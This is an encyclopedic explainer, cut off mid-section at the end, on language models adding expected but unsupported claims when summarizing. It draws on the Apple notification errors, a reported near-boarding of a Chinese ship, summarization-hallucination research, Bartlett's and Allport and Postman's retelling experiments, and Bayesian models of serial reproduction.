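# Expectation-driven confabulation when language models condense many sources

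## What is expectation-driven confabulation?

Expectation-driven confabulation is an error in which a language model, when summarizing a set of documents, adds a false statement that appears in none of them but that the surrounding material made likely. For example, a model might summarize several reports of a factory fire and mention casualties, although none of the reports do. Such errors are easy to miss because a reader who knows the subject would have guessed the same thing. Long before language models existed, psychologists found in experiments that people similarly change rumors to fit what they expect as they pass them on.

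Two recent incidents show what an error of this kind can look like, and how hard it is to be sure of the cause.

### The Apple notification

In December 2024 Apple launched a feature in the UK that condenses a user's missed app alerts into one message. On 3 January 2025 some users of the BBC News app received a message that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a 17-year-old darts player, had won his semi-final the night before but was not due to play the final until that evening. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the message came from a BBC story about the semi-final. The other two items, on a called-off arrest in South Korea and rising flu cases, were accurate. A separate summary for users of the BBC Sport app was correct about the darts, with Littler still to face Michael van Gerwen, but it turned a story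 apparently about the Brazilian tennis player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva into one about the Spanish player Rafael Nadal.

In its first public response, quoted in iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*, Apple said that the features were still in beta and that an update would mark more clearly which text was a machine summary. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* reports that the company soon suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in its test versions of iOS 18.3 and added a notice that the feature might produce unexpected results.

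The BBC knows which story the alert was based on, so anyone can see that the alert changed a semi-final win into a championship win. The cause is less clear. Expectation may have played a part, since Littler had reached the final on his debut a year earlier and a title was a likely next step. But the error could also have come from shortening the headline, because dropping the word "semi-final" can make the win read as a championship win.

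The same doubt applies to an earlier case that Willison (2024) noted, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister was summarized as "Netanyahu arrested". The error could come from expecting an arrest to follow a warrant, or from dropping the word "warrant". Another of Willison's examples fits no particular expectation: a BBC headline about Luigi Mangione, the suspect in a much-reported killing, became "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Willison understood the summaries to come from a very small model, with about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), running on the phone itself, so these cases are a poor guide to today's large models. They are also a poor guide to which way errors lean overall, since people share the most striking failures and ignore the rest.

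### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a far more dangerous error, which occurred in spring 2026 during the US war with Iran. The account comes from four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence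 report, and circulated the result. The formatting may have mattered as much as the error itself. It apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026).

The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They learned that an analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

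The published account does not establish why the chatbot erred or which chatbot it was. An official told CNN that a government system would probably have been a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. The manifest, the intercepts and the wording of the analyst's question have not been published. Expectation is a plausible cause, since weapons parts are an easy guess about a suspect ship during a war. But many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, and the model may have misread an ambiguous entry. It is also possible that one of the intercepts was wrong and the chatbot passed its content on accurately.

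Some retellings are firmer about the cause than CNN was. CNN wrote that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot "made up a conclusion" and calls the error a hallucination, the general term for model output that its sources or the facts do not support. A TechSpot subheading says the military nearly attacked the ship, whereas CNN reported that it was preparing to board. None of these retellings offers new evidence about the cause.

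### How a language model writes a summary

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They then train it to follow instructions and to give answers that human or automatic judges score highly. To get a summary, a user supplies the documents and a request, which the software joins into one long input. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning in the same way before they give the answer.

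If D stands for the documents, R for the request and w₁, w₂, w₃ for the successive tokens, the probability of a whole summary is a product:

P(summary) = P(w₁ | D, R) × P(w₂ | w₁, D, R) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, D, R) × …

The bar means "given". Each factor also depends on the model's parameters, and therefore on what the model learned in training. The formula doesn't distinguish words that D supports from words that are merely usual in similar contexts, so a sentence can be highly probable even if it has no basis in the documents.

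### Where the expectation comes from

A model's "expectation" is shorthand for the guess that a model, or a reader, would make about some point before checking the sources. The guess can draw on training, the other documents, or the request.

Suppose an editor asks a model to summarize ten reports on a storm, each from a different coastal town. Storms of that strength usually cut the power, and the model has met that pattern many times in training, so the summary may include a power cut in a town that had none. The expectation can also come from the other reports. If nine mention a flooded harbor and the tenth doesn't mention the harbor, the likely error is a sentence saying that all ten harbors flooded. The wording of the request can also create an expectation. "Summarize the damage and the deaths" presupposes that somebody died, and a model may report deaths even if there were none.

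These influences can act together, and all of them might have in the ship case: general knowledge about weapons smuggling, intercepts that may have pointed the same way, and a question whose wording outsiders have not seen. Distinguishing them is still useful because they call for different remedies. For example, an editor can quickly rewrite a leading request but cannot remove what a model learned in training.

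### Errors that look similar

Some unsupported statements in a summary have causes other than expectation, and some additions are not errors. An invented report from one of the ten towns reads, "The storm reached Easthaven at midnight. Firefighters moved forty residents to a school. Police closed the coast road." A summary might contain any of the following.

| Statement in the summary | Type |
|---|---|
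| Forty residents had to leave their homes during the night. | Reasonable inference: it follows from the report |
| Police moved forty residents to a school. | Garbling: the report's own elements, wrongly combined |
| Easthaven, a town of 9,000 people, was hit at midnight. | Outside knowledge: true, but absent from the report |
| The mayor of Easthaven collects stamps. | Random invention: nothing in the context suggests it |
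| The storm cut off Easthaven's electricity. | Expectation-driven confabulation, if it is false and the context produced it |

The condition after "if" in the last row is the hardest part to establish, because expectation-driven confabulation is defined by its cause and a person checking a summary sees only the words. The stamp collection and the power cut are equally unsupported, and inspecting one summary cannot prove that the power cut came from expectation. Proving that requires comparing many summaries in which the expectation changes and the relevant source stays the same.

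The boundaries between these categories are also less clear than a table suggests. Inference gradually becomes expectation as a claim moves further from what the report states. The text implies that the forty residents left home, and it is very probable that they were frightened, but that they lost electricity is only a reasonable guess. Careful readers can disagree about where the text stops supporting a claim. Expectation can also influence garbling. When a model mixes up who did what, expectation is probably involved if the mistakes consistently favor the more predictable version, but has little to do with it if they fall evenly on all sides. The Littler alert could be either kind of mistake.

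### Faithfulness, and intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers who study summaries had terms for some of this before chatbots were common. A summary is faithful if the sources given to the model support everything in it, whether or not it is true. Littler won that Friday's final and won again a year later, as reported in The Irish Times' *Luke Littler claims back-to-back PDC World Championship titles* (2026). The alert was therefore false for some hours and then true, but it was unfaithful throughout because the story it condensed was about a semi-final. Someone who checked the alert on Saturday, and only against the facts, would have found no error.

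In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) divided hallucinations in summaries into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the document, while extrinsic hallucinations add material that is not there and that a reader could not infer from it. Under their definitions, paraphrase and sound inference are not hallucinations.

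Maynez and colleagues' main example is a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative Party's contest to be its candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". They class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name is not in the article. The article does mention UKIP, whose leader at the time was Nigel Farage, and the most likely explanation is that "UKIP" and "Nigel" often appeared together in the system's training data. As in the Littler error, the summary also turned a win in a preliminary round into the final prize, though here the guess was wrong about the future too, since Sadiq Khan became mayor. This error is nearer the intrinsic kind, because the article does mention a winner, a mayoralty and an election. Expectation can therefore cause both kinds of error, either by adding something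 new to a summary or by distorting what the source contains.

Trained annotators judged summaries of 500 BBC articles to measure how common such errors were. Each article came with five one-sentence summaries, four from different systems and one by the BBC's own journalists, and three annotators read each one. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were factually wrong. All the systems are long retired, so these figures don't estimate what current models do. The task also made additions likely, because the systems learned from sentences that journalists had written to introduce their articles, and those sentences often contained true details missing from the text below.

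It is still disputed whether a summary may include correct details that its source lacks. The Goldsmith article, for example, never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's sentence and one system's summary both correctly gave it as 2016. Maynez and colleagues called such an addition a factual hallucination and argued that it is acceptable if it makes the summary better. They pointed to sports reports, which are duller without some knowledge of the game. The argument is weaker for anyone who reads a summary to learn what the sources contain. An intelligence officer needs to know whether the nuclear components came from the manifest or from the model's general knowledge, and an unmarked addition hides this. The same process can also produce both correct and false additions, so a model that is allowed to add the year will sometimes add the wrong winner.

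Neurologists use "confabulation" for the false memories that some patients produce, with no intent to deceive, to fill gaps in what they remember. The sense here is close to that. Some AI researchers use the word for nearly the opposite: arbitrary errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random choice of tokens. Work on semantic entropy uses it this way. That method detects errors by asking a model the same question repeatedly and measuring how far the answers differ in meaning. Errors that expectation produces, however, tend to be stable. If the context makes a power cut in Easthaven likely enough, the model may report one every time.

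## How do people change a report when they pass it on?

People make errors of this kind too. In 1902 the German psychologist William Stern had people pass a story from one to the next, with no chance to repeat or explain it, and found that it became shorter and changed along the way. Stern was the first to run such an experiment, according to Shibutani's encyclopedia article *Rumor*. Psychologists call the method a transmission chain, or serial reproduction. Later experimenters have mostly found the same thing, but they disagree about how much of the change comes from expectation and how much from ordinary forgetting, and about whether rumors outside the laboratory change in the same way.

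### "The War of the Ghosts"

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, published the best-known of these experiments in his book *Remembering* (1932). He gave British volunteers a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", which was meaningful but foreign to them, as Schwartz explains in *Remembering Bartlett*.

In the tale, two young men go down to a river one night to hunt seals. It grows foggy, they hear war cries, and they hide behind a log. Five men in a canoe find them and ask them to join a raid upriver. One refuses, saying he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes. During the fight, a warrior says the young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and thinks, "Oh, they are ghosts". He goes home, makes a fire and tells everybody what happened. When the sun rises he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he is dead.

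Bartlett tested people's memory for the tale in two ways. In repeated reproduction, the same person wrote it out from memory several times, usually first after 15 minutes and then at longer and longer intervals, as Bartlett's chapter *Experiments on Remembering* explains. In serial reproduction, a second person read the first person's version and wrote that out from memory, a third did the same with the second's, and so on.

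The table compares the original with a version that one volunteer wrote 20 hours later. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reprints that version from Bartlett's book.

| Original | The volunteer's version |
|---|---|
| Two young men go to hunt seals. | Two men go fishing. |
| One refuses to join because he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he is. | One refuses "on the ground of family ties". |
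| The young man realizes that his companions are ghosts. | Somebody cries out that the enemy are ghosts. |
| The warriors say that the young man has been shot, but he feels nothing. | Some unnamed person is injured, and the young man comes home none the worse. |
| He tells his story that night and dies at sunrise. | He starts to tell it at dawn and dies while talking. |

The volunteer left out the fog, the log and the fire. Fishing is a more ordinary outing than a seal hunt, and a man who comes home unhurt is easier to understand than one who was shot without feeling it. But some of the changes made the story stranger. In the original, the young man has been traveling with ghosts, which partly explains his death. The volunteer made the ghosts the enemy, which leaves the death unexplained. That change looks more like a mix-up than a shift toward what the volunteer expected.

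According to Schwartz, other volunteers changed canoes to rowing boats and the black thing to foam at the mouth, and some left the ghosts out or explained them away. After several retellings, the man who refused to go had an elderly mother who depended on him. The original mentions only relatives, so someone retelling the story added a likely reason for him to stay at home.

Bartlett explained such changes with the idea of a schema, a framework of knowledge built from past experience. He proposed that people keep an overall impression and a few details, and rebuild the rest from the schema. If so, they should do better with material that fits what they already know. But in Bartlett's own evidence, volunteers who followed sport closely and knew the language of cricket reports made almost every possible error when they retold a newspaper account of a match.

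Psychologists have since tested the prediction more directly. They had 80 students, in 16 chains of five, pass on Bartlett's tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and a more familiar kind of ghost story, about a driver whose passenger vanishes from the back seat. On average, the students kept 24% of the details of the familiar story and 21% of those of Bartlett's. This small advantage appeared only when students had to be exact, as if giving a statement to the police, and not when they imagined telling a friend. Both stories lost details at about the same rate along the chain, and in this experiment far more of the loss came from forgetting than from unfamiliarity.

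Bartlett relied on examples and gave few statistics, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his experiments in which one person recalled the story repeatedly. Bergman and Roediger (1999) did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* Their participants recalled the tale after 15 minutes and again after a week, and those the researchers could still reach tried again after six months. People forgot more as time passed, and a growing proportion of what they did write was distorted. At the long delays they also added new statements. Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that Bartlett also recorded examples of impressively detailed and accurate recall and tried to explain those with schemas too, although textbooks often attribute to him the view that memory is always unreliable.

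### Allport and Postman's rumor chains

Rumor became a national worry in the United States after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used transmission chains to study it. *The Basic Psychology of Rumor* (1945) reports their results and is available in Schramm's anthology *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960).

An experimenter projected a slide of a fairly dramatic scene, such as a battle or the inside of a subway car, while six or seven people waited in another room. The first person came in and stood where they couldn't see the screen, and someone who could see it described the picture to them in about twenty details. The first person then told the second, the second told the third, and so on, each instructed to be as accurate as possible. An audience of 20 to 300 people heard the retellings diverge from the picture,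 which stayed on the screen. More than forty groups took part, including college students, soldiers, schoolchildren, teachers and police officials.

Allport and Postman called the loss of details leveling. In the 11 experiments for which they plotted the loss, about 70% of the details disappeared in five or six retellings. The loss was fastest at the start. By the end of a chain of retellings, the report was so short that people could repeat it by rote, and the last two versions were more alike than any earlier pair. Details that confirmed the tellers' expectations were among the last to disappear, so a story can become more predictable through omissions alone.

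Sharpening is the emphasis on the details that remain. Sometimes a detail survived because of an odd word. The statement that a man was "remonstrating" with a boy who was stealing lasted to the end of one chain. Sometimes tellers exaggerated, turning one large Black man in a picture into four, or into a gigantic statue. Allport and Postman also classed the explanations that tellers added as sharpening. After hearing a badly confused account of the subway scene, one person concluded that there must have been an accident. Later tellers accepted the accident and made more of it. They could not know that it had begun as a guess. The same problem arises when language models summarize each other's summaries.

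In assimilation, tellers reshape a story to fit what they expect, believe or care about. Many of the changes followed the picture's theme. When retelling the battle scene, tellers added a chaplain, described more buildings in ruins, and turned a man dressed like a civilian fighter into a soldier. They never added anything foreign to a battle. They also completed fragments, changing a cinema sign from "Loew's Pa…" to "Loew's Palace". Tellers shifted stories toward their own interests. When police officers retold a scene that included a policeman, the whole story came to center on him, and the nightstick became the main object of the dispute.

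Allport and Postman listed four changes under assimilation to expectation in particular:

- A drugstore in the middle of a block moved to the corner, because Americans were used to the "corner drugstore".
- Distances on signposts changed from kilometers to miles.
- A Red Cross vehicle that was carrying explosives became one that carried medical supplies.
- A razor moved from a white man's hand to a Black man's hand.

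Of the four examples, the Red Cross truck is closest to the errors that matter in machine summaries, because the tellers replaced a surprising detail with a likely one. The picture showed the truck full of explosives, in boxes marked TNT. The tellers "ordinarily" reported medical supplies, which Allport and Postman explained as what such a truck "ought" to carry.

It is a good example, but the paper does not report how many chains made the change, at which retelling it happened, or what description the first teller heard. If that description included only a Red Cross truck, the tellers filled a gap with a reasonable guess. If it included the explosives, a teller replaced a fact with its opposite, which would be a much stronger effect of expectation.

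Allport and Postman acknowledged that their chains differed from ordinary rumor. The audience made people cautious, the instructions demanded accuracy, tellers could not question the person they heard the story from, they repeated it almost at once, and they had no personal stake in it. They thought all of these differences except the ban on questions should have made the laboratory versions more accurate than real rumors. But people who spoke without an audience gave on average twice as many details, so some of the apparent forgetting behind the 70% figure in the main experiments was probably caution.

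### The razor

In more than half of the experiments with the razor picture, the final report said the Black man was holding the razor. Several reports said he was brandishing it or threatening the white man. Writers on eyewitness testimony have often cited this result as proof that racial stereotypes can make witnesses misremember what they saw.

Treadway and McCloskey's *Cite unseen* (1987) showed that eyewitness researchers had been misreporting the experiment. None of the tellers was an eyewitness, since the first heard a description of the picture and the others heard a retelling. "More than half" also refers to chains, not people. In a chain of six or seven, one person could have moved the razor and the rest could have repeated the error in good faith. *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989), by the same two psychologists, found inaccurate accounts of the study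 throughout the eyewitness literature. In popular descriptions, the first teller still often sees the picture.

The scholars' mistake may not be a case of assimilation, even though the version they passed on suited their subject better than the real one. They may have copied each other's descriptions without reading the original.

The correct version of the experiment still leaves the cause uncertain. Allport and Postman could not say whether the change reflected hostility or only a stereotype that white tellers had absorbed without particular malice. Their paper mentions no matching picture in which the Black man held the razor. Without that comparison, some of the change could be confusion about which man held the razor, though confusion should move it in either direction. Confusion does not explain the threats and the brandishing as easily, or why Black participants almost always avoided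 mentioning color. One of them, told of a Black man in a zoot suit, described a man in a zoot suit who was "possibly" Black.

### False memories without a chain

Memory researchers have isolated the effect better by testing one person at a time on simple material. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of words that were all related to one missing word. One list included "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep".

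In the first experiment, which used lists of 12 words, people who wrote down what they remembered immediately afterward included the missing word 40% of the time. In the second, which used more and longer lists, they included it 55% of the time. On a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard. The delay was short, nobody had a motive to embellish, and the experimenters knew which word each list would suggest. But a word list is very different from a news report. "Sleep" comes to mind because it is linked to the other words, and people can think of it without any expectation about how events usually go.

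Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner came closer to that in *Scripts in Memory for Text* (1979). They wrote short stories about routine events, such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a dentist, and left out some steps of the usual sequence, which psychologists call a script. Later they showed readers a list of actions and asked how sure they were that they had read each one, from 1 (certainly not) to 7 (certainly). Actions from the story averaged about 5.5, the missing steps about 3.9, and unrelated actions that weren't in the story about 1.7. Readers were therefore unsure about the missing steps but confidently rejected the unrelated actions.

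The confusion grew when people had read more than one story with the same routine, such as a visit to a doctor and a visit to a dentist. This is the closest human parallel to the ten storm reports, in which nine flooded harbors make a tenth seem likely. But readers remembered obstacles to a character's goal better than the routine steps. Surprising facts are therefore not always forgotten, and people may remember one because it changes how the story turns out.

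All these people worked from memory. A language model has the documents in its input while it writes, so summarizing involves nothing directly equivalent to weeks of forgetting. The human results are a better guide to what people fill in when they guess than to how often a model will need to guess.

### Rumors that people can check

Allport and Postman concluded that rumor is never a sound guide to belief or action, but researchers who studied rumors outside the laboratory were less pessimistic. According to Shibutani's article, Theodore Caplow followed informal reports among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War and found that many became more accurate as they spread. Men in danger had good reason to check what they heard. They dropped details that officials denied, relied on a few channels that had brought good information before, and stopped using people who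 proved unreliable. These checks are impossible in a laboratory chain, where each person hears one version from one speaker and may not ask about it.

Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick also found no distortion when they planted a rumor at a girls' school. The principal had abruptly removed four students from a classroom, and the rumor linked them to missing exam papers. The girls cared about the matter, and Shibutani suggests that people do not easily forget details that involve them personally.

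Rumors outside the laboratory sometimes grow as they spread. After the murder of a 15-year-old girl, Warren Peterson and Noel Gist found that people kept adding details about the chief suspect, who had employed her as a babysitter. They talked about his absence from a party at the time of the crime, his relationship with his wife, and facts the police were supposedly hiding. Shibutani's explanation is that each item may become more concise while people add others to support the main theme. Allport and Postman had little chance to see this because they followed one description along one chain of tellers.

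The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani saw rumor as something people make together when they urgently want news and cannot get it from a source they trust. They pool what they know, propose interpretations, discard details that do not fit, and settle on the account that seems most plausible. He thought the chain experiments were wrong to treat rumor as an accurate first report that then decays.

What seems plausible depends on what people already believe, so this process can also produce false reports. The German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. Rumors spread among them that priests were inciting civilians to murder, that church towers held machine guns, and that Belgians were mutilating the German wounded. Fernand van Langenhove traced these stories to the soldiers' ideas about the irregular French fighters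 of the war of 1870. The rumors need not have started from an accurate report. Soldiers who shared an expectation could interpret separate events the same way, and their agreement could easily look like confirmation.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Allport and Postman defined a rumor as a claim that circulates without secure standards of evidence, and they doubted that the word applied to a report people could check against a newspaper or the radio. By that standard, some of what Caplow's soldiers passed around was not rumor. The two sides also measured accuracy differently, since the laboratory researchers compared the last version with the original description, whereas Caplow was interested in whether reports were true. A soldier who corrects a mistaken report before passing it on makes it truer but less faithful to what he heard.

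### When rumors become more accurate

Shibutani compared a large number of cases and concluded that how critically people judge a report depends largely on how excited they are. When something mildly unusual happens, people discuss it with those they normally talk to, judge reports critically, and usually arrive at a reasonably accurate account. In a catastrophe or a mob, they accept whatever fits the prevailing mood and act on reports they would otherwise question. Bored people sometimes pass on rumors they do not believe, for entertainment.

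The psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia studied how people talk when they are trying to settle whether a rumor is true. In 2004 they analyzed archived rumor discussions from the internet and other computer networks, each with at least five statements over at least two days. Attempts to make sense of the situation were the largest category, at 29% of all statements. Typically somebody introduced a rumor, others contributed information and discussed it, and the group either reached a conclusion or lost interest. This pattern fits Shibutani's description well, but the study does not show how often such groups get the answer right.

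DiFonzo and Bordia's book *Rumor Psychology* (2007) brings together laboratory and field research. In their account, rumors tend to become more accurate when people care more about the facts than about pleasing a friend or flattering their own group, when they can reach a good source, and when they can question each other through established contacts. Rumors tend to become less accurate when people are anxious, lack ways to check them, or retell them without discussion. Discussion alone is not enough, because a group that is eager to believe something can become more mistaken as it talks, and once most members agree, they may pressure the doubters to go along. In Allport and Postman's chains, as in later mathematical models of retelling, each teller hears one version and cannot check it. But Allport and Postman's tellers were calm, had nothing to gain from a better story, and were trying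 to be accurate, so real rumors can turn out more or less accurate than theirs.

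## Why would repeated retelling move a story toward what the tellers expect?

A story can drift toward what its tellers expect even when every teller tries to be accurate. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, showed mathematically why this can happen, using a model meant to explain how languages change over generations. The learners in the model make sensible use of what they hear, but a long enough chain of them still ends up reflecting what they believed beforehand, whatever the first one heard. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied the same mathematics to retelling experiments like Bartlett's.

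### A single retelling

Suppose a friend says "I bought a pear at the farmers' market", but "pear" sounds more like "bear". *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (Meylan, Nair and Griffiths, 2021) works through this case with made-up numbers. The sound fits "bear" perfectly (a score of 1) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8). But before hearing the word, the listener would have given "pear" a 90% chance and "bear" only 10%. Multiplying each score by its prior chance gives 0.72 for "pear" and 0.10 for "bear", so the probability that the word was "pear" is 0.72 / 0.82, or 88%. The listener will probably repeat "pear", although the sound favored "bear".

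This is Bayes' rule. If d is what the teller heard and h is a possible version of what happened,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, or how strongly the teller expected version h beforehand. P(d | h) measures how well the words heard, d, fit that version, and P(h | d), the posterior, is how strongly the teller believes it afterward.

Using the prior makes the listener right more often, because markets sell pears more often than bears. But the next person hears a clear "pear" and cannot know that it was partly a guess. Each teller applies the prior again, although the original evidence entered the chain only once, so the story moves toward what the tellers expect.

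Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain settles exactly at the prior if each teller picks a version at random in proportion to the posterior. Suppose the versions in circulation already occur as often as the tellers' prior says they should. The chance that the next teller picks h is then

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over everything the teller might have heard. The mix of versions stays the same from one teller to the next. Standard results about such chains show that they approach this mix from any starting point, as long as no version is a dead end that tellers can never leave.

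### A number passed down a chain

Xu and Griffiths worked out what happens to a quantity. Suppose the tellers' expectations follow a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and each teller takes in the number with a random error of variance σₓ². After hearing x, a teller's best estimate is λx + (1 − λ)μ₀, where

λ = 1 / (1 + σₓ²/σ₀²)

λ is the weight given to what the teller heard. It is close to 1 when people hear clearly or have little idea what to expect, and it falls as the errors grow.

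If the original number is x₀, the first retelling averages λx₀ + (1 − λ)μ₀. Its distance from μ₀ is λ(x₀ − μ₀), so one retelling has multiplied the gap by λ. The next does the same, and after n retellings the average is

λⁿx₀ + (1 − λⁿ)μ₀

In an invented example, a report gives a storm's top wind speed as 160 km/h. The tellers expect about 100 km/h, with a standard deviation of 20, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10, so λ = 1 / (1 + 10²/20²) = 0.8. The table also shows more careful tellers, with λ = 0.95.

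| Retellings | Average when λ = 0.8 | Average when λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 km/h | 157 km/h |
| 5 | 120 km/h | 146 km/h |
| 10 | 106 km/h | 136 km/h |
| 20 | 101 km/h | 122 km/h |

These are averages over many chains. Any one chain keeps varying, and with λ = 0.8 its late versions still have a standard deviation of about 22 km/h around 100. Reports of a mild storm drift upward, so one that starts at 60 km/h would average 87 after five retellings. The model has no general tendency to exaggerate, so it does not easily explain why some of Allport and Postman's tellers turned one man into four.

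### Testing the model with fish

Xu and Griffiths tested the model on students at Berkeley, using drawings of fish that differed only in width. The students first learned to tell farmed fish from ocean fish. The farmed fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw a fish on a screen for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it from memory. The first student in each group saw widths spread evenly over the whole range. Each later student saw the widths the previous one had set.

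The first students' fish averaged nearly the same width in both groups, 4.22 and 4.21 cm. By the 18th student, the group trained on narrow fish averaged 3.20 cm and the other 3.68 cm. Each student closed about a third of the gap to the expected width, which implies a λ of about 0.66. At that rate, less than 0.1% of the original difference remains after 18 retellings, so the final widths came from the students' expectations.

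The group trained on wider fish ended with wider fish, but both groups ended below the widths they had trained on. In a further experiment, chains of untrained students settled around 3.54 cm. Xu and Griffiths concluded that people already expect narrow fish, and that the trained chains reflected a compromise between that expectation and the training. This could explain the wide-fish group, whose 3.68 cm lies between 3.54 and the 4.72 it trained on. It cannot explain the other group, whose 3.20 cm is below both 3.54 and its training width of 3.66. A slight tendency to set every fish too narrow could explain that result, because chains magnify any consistent error, whether or not expectation caused it. With a λ of 0.66, a consistent error of 0.16 cm per retelling moves the end of the chain by almost half a centimeter.

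Chains do not always settle on one average value. Xu and Griffiths trained people on a narrow species of fish and a wide one, then showed them gray fish that could be either. For 18 of the 34 people, two clusters of widths described the results better than one. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky found that chains in which people passed on a mathematical relationship also revealed the learners' biases.

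Meylan and colleagues ran a large online game of "Telephone" in which each person repeated a spoken sentence for the next. They then compared how well several older kinds of language model predicted the changes. Models that represented the structure of the preceding words predicted them best, which suggests that people were replacing what they misheard with what the sentence led them to expect.

### An event that nobody reported

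The same reasoning applies to an event that a story either includes or leaves out. In this invented example, the original report of a storm does not mention a power cut, though tellers would expect one. Each retelling adds the power cut with a probability of 2% if it is missing and drops it with a probability of 0.5% if it is there. If pₙ is the share of chains that include it after n retellings, then

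pₙ₊₁ = 0.995pₙ + 0.02(1 − pₙ)

Starting from p₀ = 0, this gives pₙ = 0.8 × (1 − 0.975ⁿ). About 9.5% of chains include the power cut after 5 retellings, 32% after 20 and 80% in the long run.

These rates could arise if a teller is unsure about the power cut 2.5% of the time and then guesses, including it in 80% of the guesses. The other 97.5% of the time, the teller correctly repeats the version they heard. The power cut still ends up in 80% of the chains, the same share as in the guesses.

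If the rates are reversed, the example describes a surprising event that the original did report, like the explosives in Allport and Postman's Red Cross truck. After 5 retellings, 90.5% of chains still include the event. That share falls to 68% after 20 retellings and to 20% in the long run.

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two error rates, while the speed of approaching it depends on their sum. If tellers made both errors a tenth as often, the share would still eventually reach 80%, but after 20 retellings only 3.9% of chains would include the power cut. For a summary written in one or two steps, the 2% chance of adding the power cut at each step matters far more than the 80% long-run share.

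### What the model assumes

The proof requires that all the tellers share a prior, that each sees only the previous version, and that each samples from the posterior.

Repeated retelling can exaggerate the tellers' prior expectations if they always choose the version they think most likely, instead of sampling versions in proportion to their probability. In Griffiths and Kalish's example with two competing languages, half of the situations that speakers describe do not distinguish the languages, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. If learners start with a 60% preference for one language and sample, 60% of them speak it in the long run. If they always choose the likelier language, the researchers' formula gives 95%. A starting preference of 70% or 90% would also give 95%, so we can't tell from the result how strong the preference was.

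The drift also depends on each teller seeing only the previous version. Suppose each teller of the storm story also saw the original, and gave 60% of the weight to the last version, 20% to the original and 20% to expectation. The average would then settle at 130 km/h, halfway between the original speed and the expected one, instead of falling all the way to 100. Caplow's soldiers did something similar when they checked rumors against other channels.

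This second assumption fails completely when a language model summarizes a set of documents once, because there is no chain of retellings and the model still has the originals. The convergence proof therefore doesn't apply to a single summary, but Bayes' rule for one step may still apply, to the extent that the model approximates it. If a report clearly gives a wind speed, λ should be close to 1. Expectation should influence the summary most where the sources are silent, ambiguous or in conflict.

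If the same model with the same instructions handles every step, the assumption that tellers share a prior holds more closely than it would for any group of people. The assumption that tellers sample their answers is less certain to hold, because the software picks tokens at random but the model may give one answer nearly all the probability. The theory also treats a missing event as a claim that it did not happen, but a summary may leave out a real event to save space.

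Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, studied chains in which each writer could see the previous text. People more often removed or transformed parts of a story, while AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on what was there. The writers were trying to be creative, so the study does not show how models behave when they are trying to be accurate. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a model that can see the text will lose details as Allport and Postman's tellers did.

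### Measuring what a language model expects

If a chain of retellings ends at the tellers' prior, researchers can run a chain to find that prior. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022), Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins did this with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words.

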